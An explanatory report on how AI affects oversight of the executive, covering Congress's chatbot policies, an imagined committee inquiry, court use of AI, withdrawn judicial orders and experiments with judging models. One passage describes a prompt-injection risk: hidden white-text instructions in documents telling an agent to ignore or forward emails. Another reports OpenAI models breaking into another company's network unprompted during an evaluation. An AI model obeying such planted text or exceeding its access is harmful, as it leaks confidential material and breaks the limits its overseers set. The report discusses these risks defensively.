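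Officials who wilfully broke the ban, and vendors who wilfully helped them, would face civil and criminal penalties. But the executive controls federal prosecutors, so a president could, while in office, protect officials who obeyed him. Vendors might take the law more seriously because they also have to plan for the next administration.

Congress would also need to understand what it was approving, so O'Keefe proposes a Congressional AI Research Office with separate majority and minority staffs, some shared nonpartisan experts, and secure computers on which cleared staff could assess classified systems. Members could try prototypes there. This would give Congress some access to government AI before deployment, but only to systems the president wanted approved. Reporters and campaign groups would get no access.

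### A more capable executive

Winter and Bullock worry mainly about a government that understands too little about AI companies. They would hold off on strict regulation and prepare the government to regulate well if it has to. AI developers would report on their most advanced models to federal agencies and make less sensitive information public, so that academics and civil society groups could examine it. The government would test models, protect whistleblowers and hire more experts. The burden on companies would be small. Under a reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed and its successor abandoned, about five companies would each have had to send an email every few months.

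This would narrow the gap between companies and the government but could widen the one between the executive and its overseers. Much of the new capacity would go to executive agencies, including the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, whose staff have reported informally to the White House. Winter and Bullock rely on Congress and the White House to keep agencies in check, which works poorly if the White House is the source of the abuse. They take that danger seriously enough to leave broader emergency powers out of their plan, and they suggest that governments use only AI systems that follow the law. Under their plan, though, whistleblowers would report to a designated federal agency, while Forethought's post proposes letting national security whistleblowers go to Congress.

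An example from O'Keefe shows why none of these plans is enough on its own. He imagines an AI system that combines intelligence, security camera footage, purchased data and mortgage applications, identifies possible crimes, obtains warrants, and recommends whom to prosecute. A malicious government could use it to investigate its opponents and ignore its friends. If Congress had a veto but no experts, it might approve the system based on tests the executive had designed. Experts could help Congress find this flaw, but without a veto it could not quickly stop the deployment. A well-funded federal testing centre might find the flaw first but report it to the president who wanted the system. Journalists with an excellent model could notice that prosecutors were charging mostly members of one party, but only after the prosecutions had begun, and only if the court records were public.

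### Who pays, who chooses and who has to agree

A newspaper given access to a model would still have to pay for the computing power to run it, which small newsrooms might not be able to afford. Winter and Bullock would have taxpayers cover nearly all of the cost of their plan, and would spend almost without limit, arguing that even a 5% chance of improving the transition to very powerful AI would justify the expense. O'Keefe also relies on public money. That could work for Congress and the courts, which are already publicly funded. But a newspaper that accepted government money for AI would risk its independence, and one that accepted free access from a developer would depend on a company it may need to investigate.

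Whoever chooses the trusted actors can leave out their critics. Under the June order, the government helps choose which partners get early access, and it keeps the criteria secret. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) accepts that parts of the framework may have to stay confidential, but insists that the government disclose its standards and structure.

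For legislatures, a law could give access to whoever holds certain offices, such as the chair and the senior opposition member of each committee, so that access would depend mostly on election results. There is no equivalent rule for journalists or campaign groups, and an official register of trusted reporters would let a government reward friendly ones. Published criteria and a right to challenge a refusal in court would reduce this risk. The Center for American Progress wants similar protections, including mandatory disclosures and judicial review, when the government restricts a model.

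Developers have a commercial reason to sell general capabilities widely, but less reason to let outsiders use their best internal models or read their executives' logs. Davidson told Filan that few checks constrain the heads of AI companies in practice, and that the companies may be in a weak position if the executive branch demands AI without safeguards. He would prefer several regulated developers to a single government project.

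Davidson and colleagues offer two reasons why powerful people might still agree. The first is that nobody knows who will be able to seize power later, so even today's leaders have an interest in protections against a takeover. The second is that a government cannot change a supplier's terms of service on its own once they include such protections. The first reason is weak for a president who expects to keep power, but stronger for one whose party may lose the next election.

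A dispute in early 2026 tested whether a supplier can resist government pressure. The Defense Department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk while the two were in conflict over contract terms. To Winter and Bullock, the government appeared to be abusing its powers to punish the company for a lawful negotiating position. O'Keefe recounts that a federal judge granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction in March. A supplier can therefore resist such pressure, at least for a time, if it can afford to sue and a court acts quickly.

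Presidents have the most to lose from O'Keefe's scheme, but it needs a president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to become law. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported in September that President Trump remained opposed to regulating AI and that Congress was struggling to reach a consensus. Forethought's post recommends adding AI rules to the annual defence and intelligence bills, because a president who vetoes either one loses everything else in it. Congress could begin training its own staff without waiting for either bill.

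## How legislatures use AI to question the executive

Congress had started giving its staff AI tools before the 2026 disputes over early access to unreleased models. Staff use models that anybody can buy, mostly through chat products. *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (The Washington Post, August 2026) cites people familiar with House operations who said Congress adopted AI quickly partly to keep pace with the executive branch. The Committee on House Administration (2024), which manages the House's internal affairs, had already warned that Congress's technology lags behind the executive's and that this would increasingly hurt oversight.

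Marci Harris, a co-founder of the POPVOX Foundation, a nonprofit that helps legislatures use technology, treats this as one part of a wider "pacing problem". According to the Brennan Center's account of her work, Congress also falls behind the industries it regulates and is slow to modernise its own offices.

### What Congress has

The House banned Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, in March 2024. Its cybersecurity office feared that the tool would leak House data to cloud services the House had not approved, according to Reuters' *US Congress bans staff use of Microsoft's AI Copilot, Axios reports* (2024). The House adopted a general AI policy that September. According to a POPVOX review described in The New York Times' *ChatGPT, other chatbots approved for official use in the Senate*, staff may generally use AI for internal work that involves no sensitive information or major decisions.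 A manager has to approve more delicate uses, such as drafting talking points or letters to constituents. Staff may not make deepfakes or enter a constituent's personal details while working on that person's case.

A year later Speaker Mike Johnson announced that the House would offer staff up to 6,000 one-year licences for a version of Copilot with stronger data protections, as Axios' *Microsoft Copilot AI lands in the House* (2025) reported. By December 2025, 150 members' offices had licences, according to a hearing of the House Subcommittee on Modernization and Innovation. Committees, which run most investigations, became eligible for licences in January 2026, but they have to write a plan for using AI before they receive them. By August about half of the 6,000 licences were in use.

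The Senate approved three chatbots in March 2026: Microsoft's Copilot Chat, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise. Every Senate employee can use Copilot Chat and gets a free licence for one of the other two, according to the memo published in 404 Media's *Here’s the Memo Approving Gemini, ChatGPT, and Copilot for Use*. The Senate had allowed chatbots since 2023, but only for research or with non-sensitive data. FedScoop's *ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot approved for use with Senate data* reported that these three were the first that staff could use with official Senate data under a risk system from October 2025. Roll Call's *Congress has been slow on AI. This staffer tried his own thing* (2026) reported that the Senate's security team was assessing about 40 more AI tools in April.

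AI use in Congress varies from office to office. In *Can Congress Use AI?* (Tews 2026), Aubrey Wilson, who trains congressional staff for POPVOX, says that some members have banned AI from their offices and that many staff have never written a prompt. In other offices, staff use AI freely and pay little attention to the rules. The Washington Post interviewed more than two dozen lawmakers and staff, most of whom said they did not know the rules. The penalties include suspension and dismissal, but nobody could name anyone either chamber had disciplined. Enforcement depends largely on staff reporting their colleagues or themselves.

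In the summer of 2026, an aide to Representative Anna Paulina Luna pasted a chatbot's reply into the public summary of an amendment to the annual defence bill, including a time stamp and the words "Claude responded". Staff may write such summaries with AI, so the aide broke no rule, but apparently nobody read the first line before filing the summary. If staff were as careless with a letter to an agency, the letter could misstate a date or cite a law that doesn't exist, which would give the agency an excuse to delay its answer. Some offices take more care. Senator Elissa Slotkin's staff must take AI training, may not use AI to produce finished speeches, and face unannounced spot checks.

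### One inquiry from start to finish

Suppose a House committee wants to know why the Energy Department cancelled several hundred grants for wind and solar projects, and whether officials picked the projects for political reasons.

The staff start by *gathering records*. A model can read the department's award notices, budget documents and past testimony, work out which offices probably handled the cancellations, and draft a request naming those offices, the dates and the types of document. Someone has to confirm that every office and programme in the draft exists, because chatbots sometimes invent bills and could just as easily invent a programme. When the documents arrive, the model can point out gaps, such as a missing attachment mentioned in an email. Staff then have to find out whether the department withheld the attachment or lost it.

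The model can then look for contradictions by recording who claimed what in each document, when, and on which page. Suppose an official testified that engineers reviewed every project before the department cancelled it, but a spreadsheet lists 40 cancellations in the week before the review began. The model can put the two side by side. A person still has to check both pages, since the spreadsheet might be a draft or the date might record something else. Page references make this much quicker. According to Roll Call, Zachary Florman, a Democratic aide, built a bot that summarises bills and gives page numbers so that users can check its work.

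Checking what a model found does not reveal what it missed. Staff can estimate how much it missed by reading a random sample of the documents themselves, or by adding a few contradictions they already know about and counting how many the model catches.

A test by the Congressional Research Service suggests that such checks are worthwhile. Its director told a hearing that the service had six models summarise about 1,000 bills over two years, and that fewer than 3% of the summaries met its standards for accuracy, coherence, relevance and objectivity (FedScoop, *CRS tried to use AI*, 2026). The figure probably understates what the best models of late 2026 can do, because some of the tests were up to two years old. The standard was also demanding. Congress publishes these summaries as neutral descriptions of the law, so a summary that is accurate but slightly slanted fails. By contrast, a list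 of possible contradictions can be useful even if half of them are false, as long as staff treat them as leads and have time to follow them up.

The committee then has to choose witnesses. A Republican aide told The Washington Post that his subcommittee had used AI to suggest witnesses for a hearing and to help write the questions. In the grants inquiry, a model could count how many of the cancellation emails each person wrote, received or approved, and might identify a mid-level official nobody on the committee had heard of. A model working only from public sources would tend to suggest people who are already well known. Staff also have to find out what may not be in any document, such as whether the official fears retaliation and would rather talk privately first.

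AI is most useful for questioning witnesses when members are preparing. House members usually get five minutes each, and an evasive witness can use up most of that. A model can play the official in a rehearsal and draft a follow-up for each likely answer. For example, if the official repeats that engineers reviewed every project, the member can show him the spreadsheet, and if he says he doesn't remember, the member can ask who would. A person has to check that no question reveals a confidential source, such as by quoting a document that only three people had seen.

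Using a chatbot during the hearing is riskier, because if it gives a wrong number, the witness can spend the remaining time correcting it. In April 2026 Senator Angus King used his phone at a hearing to ask Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, about wind and solar capacity, and then pressed Energy Secretary Chris Wright about cancelled renewable energy projects. King told NOTUS for its article *Lawmakers on Capitol Hill Are Learning to Love AI* that Claude is very useful for data but that its analysis needs care.

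The last step is *following up*. Officials often promise in hearings to send an answer later. A model can list each promise in the transcript, draft reminders, and compare the written answers with the questions to find any the department dodged. Committees may neglect this tedious work once they have moved on to the next hearing. Staff should check the list against the transcript, because "we will look into that" may not be a promise to report back. Members then decide whether a poor answer justifies a subpoena or a cut to the department's budget.

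### Why security staff restrict agentic tools

Most of this work would be faster if an AI system could search the committee's files by itself. According to the March memo, the Senate's Copilot Chat does not search drives, shared folders, email or Teams chats on its own, and can use only what a user gives it. The Decoder reported in *US House starts pilot program with Microsoft's Copilot AI assistant* that the House's Copilot can connect to emails and stored documents. An agentic tool could also act on what it found, for instance by sending a message.

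There are good reasons not to give AI agents access to a legislature's internal systems. An investigating committee holds the names of whistleblowers, notes on its strategy and documents supplied in confidence, all of which an agent with access could leak. Committees also receive many of their documents from the people they are investigating. Someone could hide an instruction in one of those files to ignore certain emails or forward others, in white text that a model would read but a person wouldn't notice. A chat tool with no access to other systems could at worst give a misleading answer, but an agent that can send email might forward the messages.

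Agents can also do damage without an attacker. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into another company's network without being told to, according to the senators' letter that Senator Schiff's office published. The models were undergoing an internal evaluation, so the incident is weak evidence of how often an ordinary office assistant would misbehave. It is still a reason to limit what an agent can access rather than rely on instructions.

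The restrictions make some oversight work impractical. An agent could watch for new deliveries from a department and compare each one with everything the committee already holds, including testimony from earlier inquiries. With a chat tool, staff have to upload documents in batches, and the model cannot detect a contradiction between two documents that are never uploaded together. If the Energy Department delivers 5,000 documents, two of which contradict each other, and staff upload them in random batches of 50, the chance that those two land in the same batch is (50 − 1)/(5,000 − 1), or about 1%. Sorting the documents by subject first would raise that chance considerably. Staff could also have the model extract the names, dates and claims from each batch and compare the extracts, but they would lose any detail the model left out.

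Restrictions can also push staff towards tools that the chambers don't control. One Republican aide told The Washington Post that he had exported all his phone contacts and years of text messages to a personal Claude account, so that it could keep a database of every reporter he had dealt with. An investigator who did the same could expose a whistleblower, however secure the official systems were.

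A compromise would be to run an agent in a sealed workspace with copies of one inquiry's documents and no connection to email or the internet. A hidden instruction could still distort the agent's findings, but the agent could not send anything out. In 2024 the Committee on House Administration listed a secure AI "sandbox" for House offices among the questions for the next Congress. Classified inquiries would need their own separate systems. The New York Times could not find out what rules apply to Senate staff who handle classified material, and neither party's staff on the Senate Intelligence Committee would explain.

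### Expertise inside the legislature

Questioning an agency about its AI systems takes technical expertise, and Congress used to have more of it in-house. The Office of Technology Assessment produced about 750 reports in 23 years, on subjects from acid rain to the accuracy of polygraphs. Committee heads requested the reports, and a politically balanced board of a dozen legislators approved them. The office cost $22 million a year when Congress closed it in 1995 as part of Newt Gingrich's push for smaller government.

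Moran (2026), in *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, argues that Congress should rebuild the Office of Technology Assessment. He writes that six of the largest technology companies together employ one lobbyist for every 1.5 members of Congress. Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, estimates in *Transformer* that an equivalent office would now cost close to $100 million a year. He adds that it would have to suit a Congress whose committees matter less than they did in the 1990s. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute calls the office's partial successor, a technology team in the Government Accountability Office, "better than nothing".

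In-depth reports would help a committee most when it is choosing what to investigate or judging a complicated system. They would help less when staff have a hearing in a few days and need to know whether a deleted log can be recovered. For that, a committee needs a technologist on its own staff or on loan. The Committee on House Administration borrowed one from the Government Accountability Office for its work on AI, but such loans have become rare, according to FedScoop.

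Germany's parliament never closed its technology assessment office, and was among the first to publish a parliamentary study of generative AI, six months after the launch of ChatGPT, according to Transformer. This shows that a permanent office can respond quickly to a new technology, though a study does not by itself make members better at questioning ministers. Canada relies on a group of about a dozen AI experts who regularly advise policymakers. Legislatures around the world have also been adding AI to their routine work for several years, as *Representative Bodies in the AI Era Vol 1* describes, but doing paperwork faster does not necessarily mean scrutinising the government more closely.

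In May 2026 the acting Librarian of Congress, Robert Newlen, asked senators for $5.4 million for a secure platform on which the library could train AI models and use confidential data. According to FedScoop's *Acting Librarian of Congress seeks funding boost for enterprise AI platform*, he said the library would be willing to lead development of a platform for all of Congress. His main example was the backlog of bill summaries, since 12 people had to summarise the more than 14,000 bills that members had introduced in that Congress. A platform built for confidential data could also host the sealed workspaces that investigators need. It might still leave Congress dependent on vendors, since Newlen had discussed the library's plans in general terms with OpenAI's chief executive, and senators asked whether a large cloud company would build the platform.

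Wilson (2026) asked House appropriators for $1 million to set up a nonpartisan office that would train members and staff to use approved AI tools. She also requested $650,000 for eight of Congress's support agencies to experiment with AI.

### Speeches, mail or oversight

A press secretary told The Washington Post that AI saves her three or four hours a week. If each user of the House's roughly 3,000 active Copilot licences saved three hours a week, the total would be about 9,000 hours, equivalent to about 225 full-time staff. That would add a lot to Congress's capacity, but one aide's estimate is weak evidence, and she spends much of her time dealing with local reporters.

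The best measurements concern speeches. Decker, in *Who Uses AI in Congress?*, ran the Congressional Record and all bills from two Congresses through software that detects AI-written text. About 3% of floor speeches were largely written by AI, compared with 26% of "extensions of remarks", the part of the Record where members put tributes, congratulations and other material they never deliver aloud. Decker found no sign that members who used AI introduced more bills or that their bills had different aims. Detection software can make mistakes, but these alone are unlikely to explain so wide a gap between speeches and extensions.

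AI may have changed oversight in ways these results don't capture. POPVOX, commenting on Decker's study, objected that counting bills misses oversight and casework (helping constituents deal with agencies). A reader of the Record also couldn't tell whether a model had found a contradiction in a department's files. So far, the evidence that AI helps with oversight is limited to anecdotes such as King's hearing and the subcommittee's witness list, while there are many examples of its use for speeches, press work and mail. Members have a reason to put those uses first, because voters are more likely to see a newspaper column than a well-prepared question.

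Mail can still contribute to oversight, because constituents' complaints alert Congress to problems at agencies. An office that sorts complaints by agency and problem might notice that 30 people have waited six months for the same benefit. A single office may receive only two or three of those letters, so the pattern would be clearer if many offices pooled their complaints. House rules forbid staff from giving a chatbot constituents' personal information. Offices would have to remove names and other identifying details first, which is extra work but wouldn't stop them from counting delayed benefits.

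### Majority and minority

Because the majority controls most subpoenas, it has more private documents for a model to analyse. But the minority has fewer staff, so it may benefit more from a tool that reads quickly.

Florman's bot is one tool that suits the minority. Besides summarising bills, it monitors the websites of the House clerk and the majority leader and flags procedural moves such as self-executing rules, which let the House adopt a change without a separate vote. Minority members can easily miss these when a bill moves fast. Roll Call reported that he built the bot in his free time, with his own Gemini subscription and no coding skills. It uses only public information, so it needs no subpoena. Copilot might be less helpful for partisan work because it refuses to criticise parties or politicians.

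Both parties have some say over a committee's official tools. According to the Committee on House Administration, when House committees request their budgets, the chair and the senior minority member have to present bipartisan plans, including plans for new technology. This requirement makes it harder for a chair to buy AI for only one side, but it doesn't give the minority the documents the chair has obtained, or time to use them before a hearing.

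Democrats will take over the committee chairs in January 2027, which will let them demand the Energy Department's files. Republican staff will then search public records for what the majority has left out.

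## How judges and court staff use AI

A court can act only after somebody sues, but it can then order an agency to hand over documents, whichever party controls Congress. It can also stop the executive quickly, as one did when Anthropic won an injunction against the Defense Department.

Judges also have to give reasons, which the losing side can attack on appeal, and they normally rely on the evidence and arguments that the parties present. In *United States v. Sineneng-Smith* (2020), the Supreme Court threw out an appeals court's ruling because the judges had replaced the parties' arguments with their own. A judge therefore can't use AI to look for abuses, and a judge who asks a chatbot for facts about a litigant may bring in evidence that neither side has seen. AI is more useful for the reading, research and writing that judges and their staff must do once a case is filed.

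### Six tasks inside a court

| Task | What goes in | What comes out | What an error could cost a party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managing cases | Filings, deadlines, court rules | Sorted filings, a schedule, notices of defects | A valid appeal rejected or delayed |
| Summarising the record | Evidence, transcripts, briefs | A summary or timeline with page numbers | The judge never sees the page that would have won the case |
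| Legal research | A legal question | Statutes and earlier decisions | A ruling under the wrong law |
| Checking citations | A brief or a draft opinion | Cases and quotations that don't match their sources | A ruling based on an invented case, or a false accusation against a careful lawyer |
| Testing a draft | The draft and both sides' briefs | Arguments the draft fails to answer | A correct ruling changed for a bad reason |
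| Deciding | The facts and the law | An outcome with reasons | Money, a right or liberty, without a judge having weighed the case |

Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, surveyed a random sample of 502 US federal judges in December 2025, and 112 answered. More than 60% had used an AI tool in their work, but only 22% used one weekly or daily. Legal research was the most common use, at 30%, followed by reviewing documents, at 16%. Of the 110 judges who answered the question about tasks, five used AI to inform decisions and two to make them. Judges interested in AI may have been more likely to reply, and some respondents did not know what their clerks were doing. Use has probably grown since. Bloomberg Law's *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead, Judges Say* reported in March 2026 that judges were increasingly trying AI for jury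 instructions, procedural histories and questions to ask at hearings.

Courts use AI in bulk for case management. In 2025, people without lawyers filed 49% of appeals in the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, and their papers were often handwritten. Judge Sidney Thomas, who leads the federal judiciary's AI task force, said AI now turns these papers into readable text, according to InternetUA's *Судова система США готує нові правила використання ШІ* (2026), which relays a Reuters report. Three appeals courts also use AI to check tens of thousands of filings against their procedural rules. Mistakes in this work are fairly easy to correct, provided a clerk looks at a filing before the court rejects it.

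Legal research is riskier. One judge told Jaitley and colleagues about a law clerk who asked an AI tool for a memo on a question she had already researched. Ten of the 11 cases it cited were fake. Tools connected to a legal database invent fewer cases, but they can still misstate what a real case decided. Citation-checking software has a similar limit, since confirming that a quotation exists is easier than confirming that the case supports the point.

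Testing a draft ruling may be the safest of the more ambitious uses, because the judge has already reached a view. She can ask a model to write the losing side's likely appeal, then check each argument against the briefs. If she recognises a bad argument as bad, she loses only a few minutes.

### The two withdrawn orders

On 30 June 2025, Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey refused to dismiss a lawsuit by CorMedix shareholders. His opinion gave wrong outcomes for earlier cases, included quotations that did not appear in the decisions it cited, and quoted the defendants as making statements they denied making. Three weeks later a lawyer for the company wrote to the court about errors in the opinion, and Neals withdrew it the next day, according to ABA Journal's *Federal judge withdraws opinion after lawyer points out fake quotes*.

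On 20 July, Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in public schools, in an order he later admitted his staff had used AI to draft. The order named people who were not parties to the case, misquoted the law, and relied on sworn declarations by people who appeared nowhere in the case. He replaced it three days later, after the defendants asked for a correction. Insurance Journal's *Federal Judge in Mississippi Admits Staff Used AI to Draft Inaccurate Order* (2025) reported that he called the mistakes "clerical" and refused the state attorney general's request to put the original back on the public docket.

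Both judges explained themselves in October, after Senator Chuck Grassley, chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to them. Neals (2025) said a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research without permission. The judge's ban on using AI for research or drafting had until then been only verbal. Wingate (2025) said a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order from public documents in the case. Each judge said his chambers had published an early draft without the usual reviews, which include citation-checking software.

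If so, the errors got through because the reviewers never saw the drafts. But the usual software might not have caught everything. It could have flagged a quotation that doesn't appear in the published decision, but to find an invented declaration, someone would have had to compare the order with the case file. Wingate now requires a second clerk to review every draft independently, and staff attach a printout of each cited case. Neals has put his ban in writing.

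The errors may not have changed the outcome of either case. Law360's *Grassley Probes Judges' Possible AI Use In Faulty Rulings* reported that Neals again declined to dismiss the lawsuit in his corrected opinion. Wingate maintained that his core legal reasoning was sound. But a court that blocks a state law with an order containing invented facts gives the government an easy reason to disparage the ruling.

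Grassley commended the judges for admitting their mistakes. In a speech published in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Calls on the Federal Judiciary to Formally Regulate AI Use*, he urged every judge to adopt formal safeguards and warned that Congress would step in if the courts did not fix the problem. He also worried that both mistakes had surfaced only because the parties had good lawyers, and that a litigant who was poor or had no lawyer might never have noticed them.

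### Rules in federal and state courts

The federal judiciary sent interim guidance to all its judges and staff on 31 July 2025, eleven days after Wingate's order. It did not publish the text, but the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) summarised it for Grassley. The guidance cautions judges against delegating core functions, such as deciding cases, to AI. It recommends that they verify everything AI produces and take extreme care with novel legal questions. It also says they should consider whether to disclose their use of AI, but does not require them to disclose it.

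In September 2026, Thomas said that his task force had prepared 30 recommendations, including the July guidance, and that more could follow within a year. In the meantime, how AI is used depends on the court and often on the judge. "We're all operating on an ad hoc basis," Judge Xavier Rodriguez said in MLex's *How 3 Courts Are Approaching AI Adoption*, noting that the 94 federal districts have roughly 94 separate IT departments. In the survey by Jaitley and colleagues, a third of judges let their staff use AI, a fifth formally prohibited it, and about a quarter had no official policy. Only 39% recalled court administrators offering them training, and most of those judges had attended.

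The judiciary has also considered a new rule of evidence, Rule 707, for machine-generated evidence that a party presents without an expert witness. Public comment closed in February 2026. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that disputes, including over how to define AI, have stalled the wider effort to write AI rules, and that officials are moving towards shelving it.

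New York's state courts have been stricter. Their interim policy took effect on 10 October 2025, according to Law360's *NY State Courts Release AI Rules For Judges, Staff* (2025). It limits judges and staff to approved generative AI products and requires training, according to The Law Reporters' *New York State Courts Issue AI Use Policy for Judges and Staff* (2025). It also covers personal devices that employees use for official work, according to CADE's *New York courts adopt interim policy on AI use*. A list of approved products would have stopped Neals's intern from using an unapproved chatbot only if the intern had obeyed it, and the intern was already breaking both Neals's rules and the law school's.

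### A national experiment in Pakistan

The best evidence on what happens when judges get AI comes from Pakistan, which has fewer than two judges per 100,000 people, compared with 22 in the European Union. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, worked with the country's judiciary to build JudgeGPT, a chatbot that uses OpenAI's GPT-4 models and searches about 128,000 Pakistani judicial opinions and 943 statutes. They enrolled 1,559 judges, about half of the country's trial bench, and assigned them at random to three groups:

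- 1,197 got JudgeGPT and training in how to use it for judicial work;
- 180 got JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law;
- 182 got only the general course.

Judges who took the tailored course logged in about 56 times, compared with about 10 for those who had the tool and the general course. The tailored course also led judges to ask fewer open-ended legal questions, where false answers are hard to spot, and to use the tool more for tasks such as improving a text.

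A district where about 20% of judges, a typical share, had received the tool and the tailored training resolved about 1,848 more cases a year, an increase of 6.3%. Appeals per resolved case fell slightly. But the court records don't cover individual judges, so these results come from comparing districts, and they include only one year after the training. The increase also looks surprisingly large. If only the trained judges sped up, each would have had to resolve almost a third more cases, using a tool they opened once or twice a week. The trained judges' colleagues may have learned from them, or those districts may have improved for other reasons.

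The evidence on quality is encouraging but indirect. Mehmood and colleagues had a GPT model compare opinions that each judge wrote before and after the training. The model rated the later opinion better in 59% of comparisons for judges who had the tool and tailored training, and in 42% for the control group. Its choices matched those of two Pakistani lawyers about as often as the lawyers agreed with each other. However, a GPT model might rate prose more highly when another GPT model helped to write it. It is also too early to know how often higher courts will reverse these judges.

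### Models that decide cases

Experiments in which a model decides the whole case are more artificial. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-5 a problem that the legal scholars Klerman and Spamann had put to 61 US federal judges. In the problem, a woman is seriously injured in a car crash, and a court sets her damages for pain and similar harms at $750,000. Kansas caps such damages at $250,000 and Nebraska has no cap, so she would receive $500,000 more if Nebraska law applies.

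Some versions of the problem told the judge to apply a rule that the law of the place of the accident governs. Others used a vaguer standard, the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which the experimenters took to mean the state where both people lived. The experimenters also varied where the crash happened and which person seemed more sympathetic, making eight versions in all. GPT-5 decided each version 25 times and gave the legally correct answer in all 200 runs, while the judges did so 52% of the time.

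Some of the judges' departures from the law were systematic. They applied the Kansas cap in 31% of cases, although the law called for it in 46%, and they strayed further when interpreting a standard than when following a rule. Posner and Saran suggest that the judges may have thought it unjust to leave a badly injured woman with a third of her damages. They would not be alone in that view, since fourteen state supreme courts have struck down caps of this kind. A standard also gives judges some discretion, and the experiment may have counted legitimate uses of it as errors.

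*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) reported a similar result from an earlier experiment, which gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 federal judges had already decided. GPT-4o followed precedent regardless of how sympathetic the defendant seemed, whereas sympathy influenced the judges.

A model that applies the letter of the law could help or hinder a court in checking the executive. It would rule against an official who plainly exceeds a statute, whatever the political pressure, but it might approve the "perfect enforcement" of minor offences that Rozenshtein fears. Both experiments also gave the model a complete file with good arguments on each side, which many real litigants can't provide.

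### Reviewing a record of 200,000 pages

In the United States, people can challenge an agency's decision in court as arbitrary, and the judge normally reviews it using the record the agency compiled. Suppose an agency approves a copper mine upstream of a salmon river, saying that no study had shown harm to salmon at the expected copper levels. A fishing association sues, and the agency files a 200,000-page record.

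At two minutes a page, a clerk would need more than three years of full-time work to read everything. The law lets judges concentrate on the pages the parties cite, which here total 1,500. That works well if the association could afford lawyers who read the rest.

The judge first writes down what she has to decide: whether the agency had evidence of harm, whether it dealt with that evidence, and whether its stated reason fits the record. Her staff then have a model go through all 200,000 pages and list everything relevant to these questions, with page numbers. JudgeGPT's underlying models can process about 250 pages at once, so they would need at least 800 batches. Models that accept longer texts would need fewer.

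A court can use the briefs to test how well a model finds relevant pages. Suppose the parties cite 60 pages about copper and salmon. If the model flags 54 of them without seeing the briefs, it has found 90% of the cited pages. It may do worse on pages that nobody cited, such as a badly scanned table, so a clerk also reads a random sample of the pages it didn't flag. If the model flags 900 pages in total, reading them takes about 30 hours.

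One of these pages is a memo in which the agency's own biologist reports that young salmon died at half the expected copper level. Neither side mentioned it. The judge shouldn't rely on the memo before hearing from both sides, because a later study might have corrected it. She sends them the page number and asks for short written arguments. If she finds that the agency ignored the memo, she can set the approval aside and make the agency decide again.

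The judge has to word her questions to the model carefully. Courts assess an agency by the reasons it gave at the time, but a model asked whether the approval was reasonable might produce a better justification than the agency did. If the judge adopted it, she would be excusing the agency's failure to explain its decision. The model might also use facts about copper from its training that are not in the record. Asking narrow questions and requiring page numbers reduces both risks.

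A model also can't find documents that the agency left out of the record, but it can list the missing ones that the record mentions, such as an appendix to the biologist's memo. The association can then ask the judge to order the agency to produce them. An email that no other document mentions will probably stay hidden. Even if the association wins, the agency may approve the mine again a year later with a better explanation.

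### Objections and replies

Grassley told the Senate that it confirms federal judges, "not computer software", to do the work of judging. Judges have long delegated first drafts to law clerks, though, and they answer for whatever they sign. But a judge can ask a clerk why a draft omits a case and expect an honest answer, whereas a model may invent a reason. A judge who reads a fluent draft can also make up her mind before she has thought about the case. To avoid this, she can reach a tentative decision first and then use AI to look for weaknesses in it.

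*Secret influences* on a ruling are harder to guard against. JudgeGPT has a standing instruction that judges can neither see nor change. The published version is harmless. It tells the model to help with research and drafting and to cite only cases it has been given. But a government or vendor could try to sway rulings by adding a line that tells the model to give officials the benefit of the doubt. Even the choice of model can matter. Rizner's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* argues that when a court chooses a model, it chooses among competing philosophies of contract. The paper recommends that users disclose their models and prompts and check important advice on several systems.

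Appeals protect litigants against bad legal reasoning better than against a slanted selection of facts. Judges must publish their reasons, so a higher court can correct biased reasoning whether the bias came from a model or a person. But if a model had left the biologist's memo out of its results, a higher court could not have detected the omission by reading the judge's opinion. Courts could therefore keep logs of what staff asked and what the model returned, and have a second model repeat the search. They may resist disclosing those logs, since judges don't normally reveal what they discuss with their clerks.

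If many courts use the same model, they may also make the same mistake. Suppose 100 judges face the same question and each has a 10% chance of getting it wrong. If they work independently, about ten will err, and the conflicting rulings will alert higher courts to the problem. If they all follow one model, there is a 10% chance that all 100 will err, with no conflicting rulings to reveal the problem. The counterargument is that inconsistency is also unfair. In the car crash experiment, a victim's $500,000 depended partly on which judge she got. A shared error is also easier to fix once found, and courts can look for one by regularly testing the model on problems with known answers.

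AI could widen the gap between rich and poor litigants. A rich company can have a model test its brief hundreds of times and can pay lawyers to check the court's order for errors. People without lawyers may file briefs containing falsehoods generated by a chatbot. By March 2026 the French lawyer Damien Charlotin had recorded 808 US cases involving AI-generated falsehoods, according to D.C. Bar's *Guardrails First*, and courts have penalised both lawyers and people representing themselves. But poorer litigants could also benefit if courts use AI well. For example, AI has made it easier for the Ninth Circuit to read their handwritten appeals. A court could also use AI to check every citation in both sides' briefs and in its own draft before ruling, so that catching a fake quotation would no longer depend on who could afford a lawyer.

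## Searching millions of documents in lawsuits and official investigations

In the copper mine example, the agency had to file its record with the court, but most lawsuits and investigations begin without such a record. The documents are on the servers of the company or agency under suspicion, and somebody has to make it hand them over and then find the few that matter. Lawyers have used software to search documents for decades, and researchers have measured the results more carefully than those of AI in legislatures or judges' chambers.

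### Legal powers to obtain records

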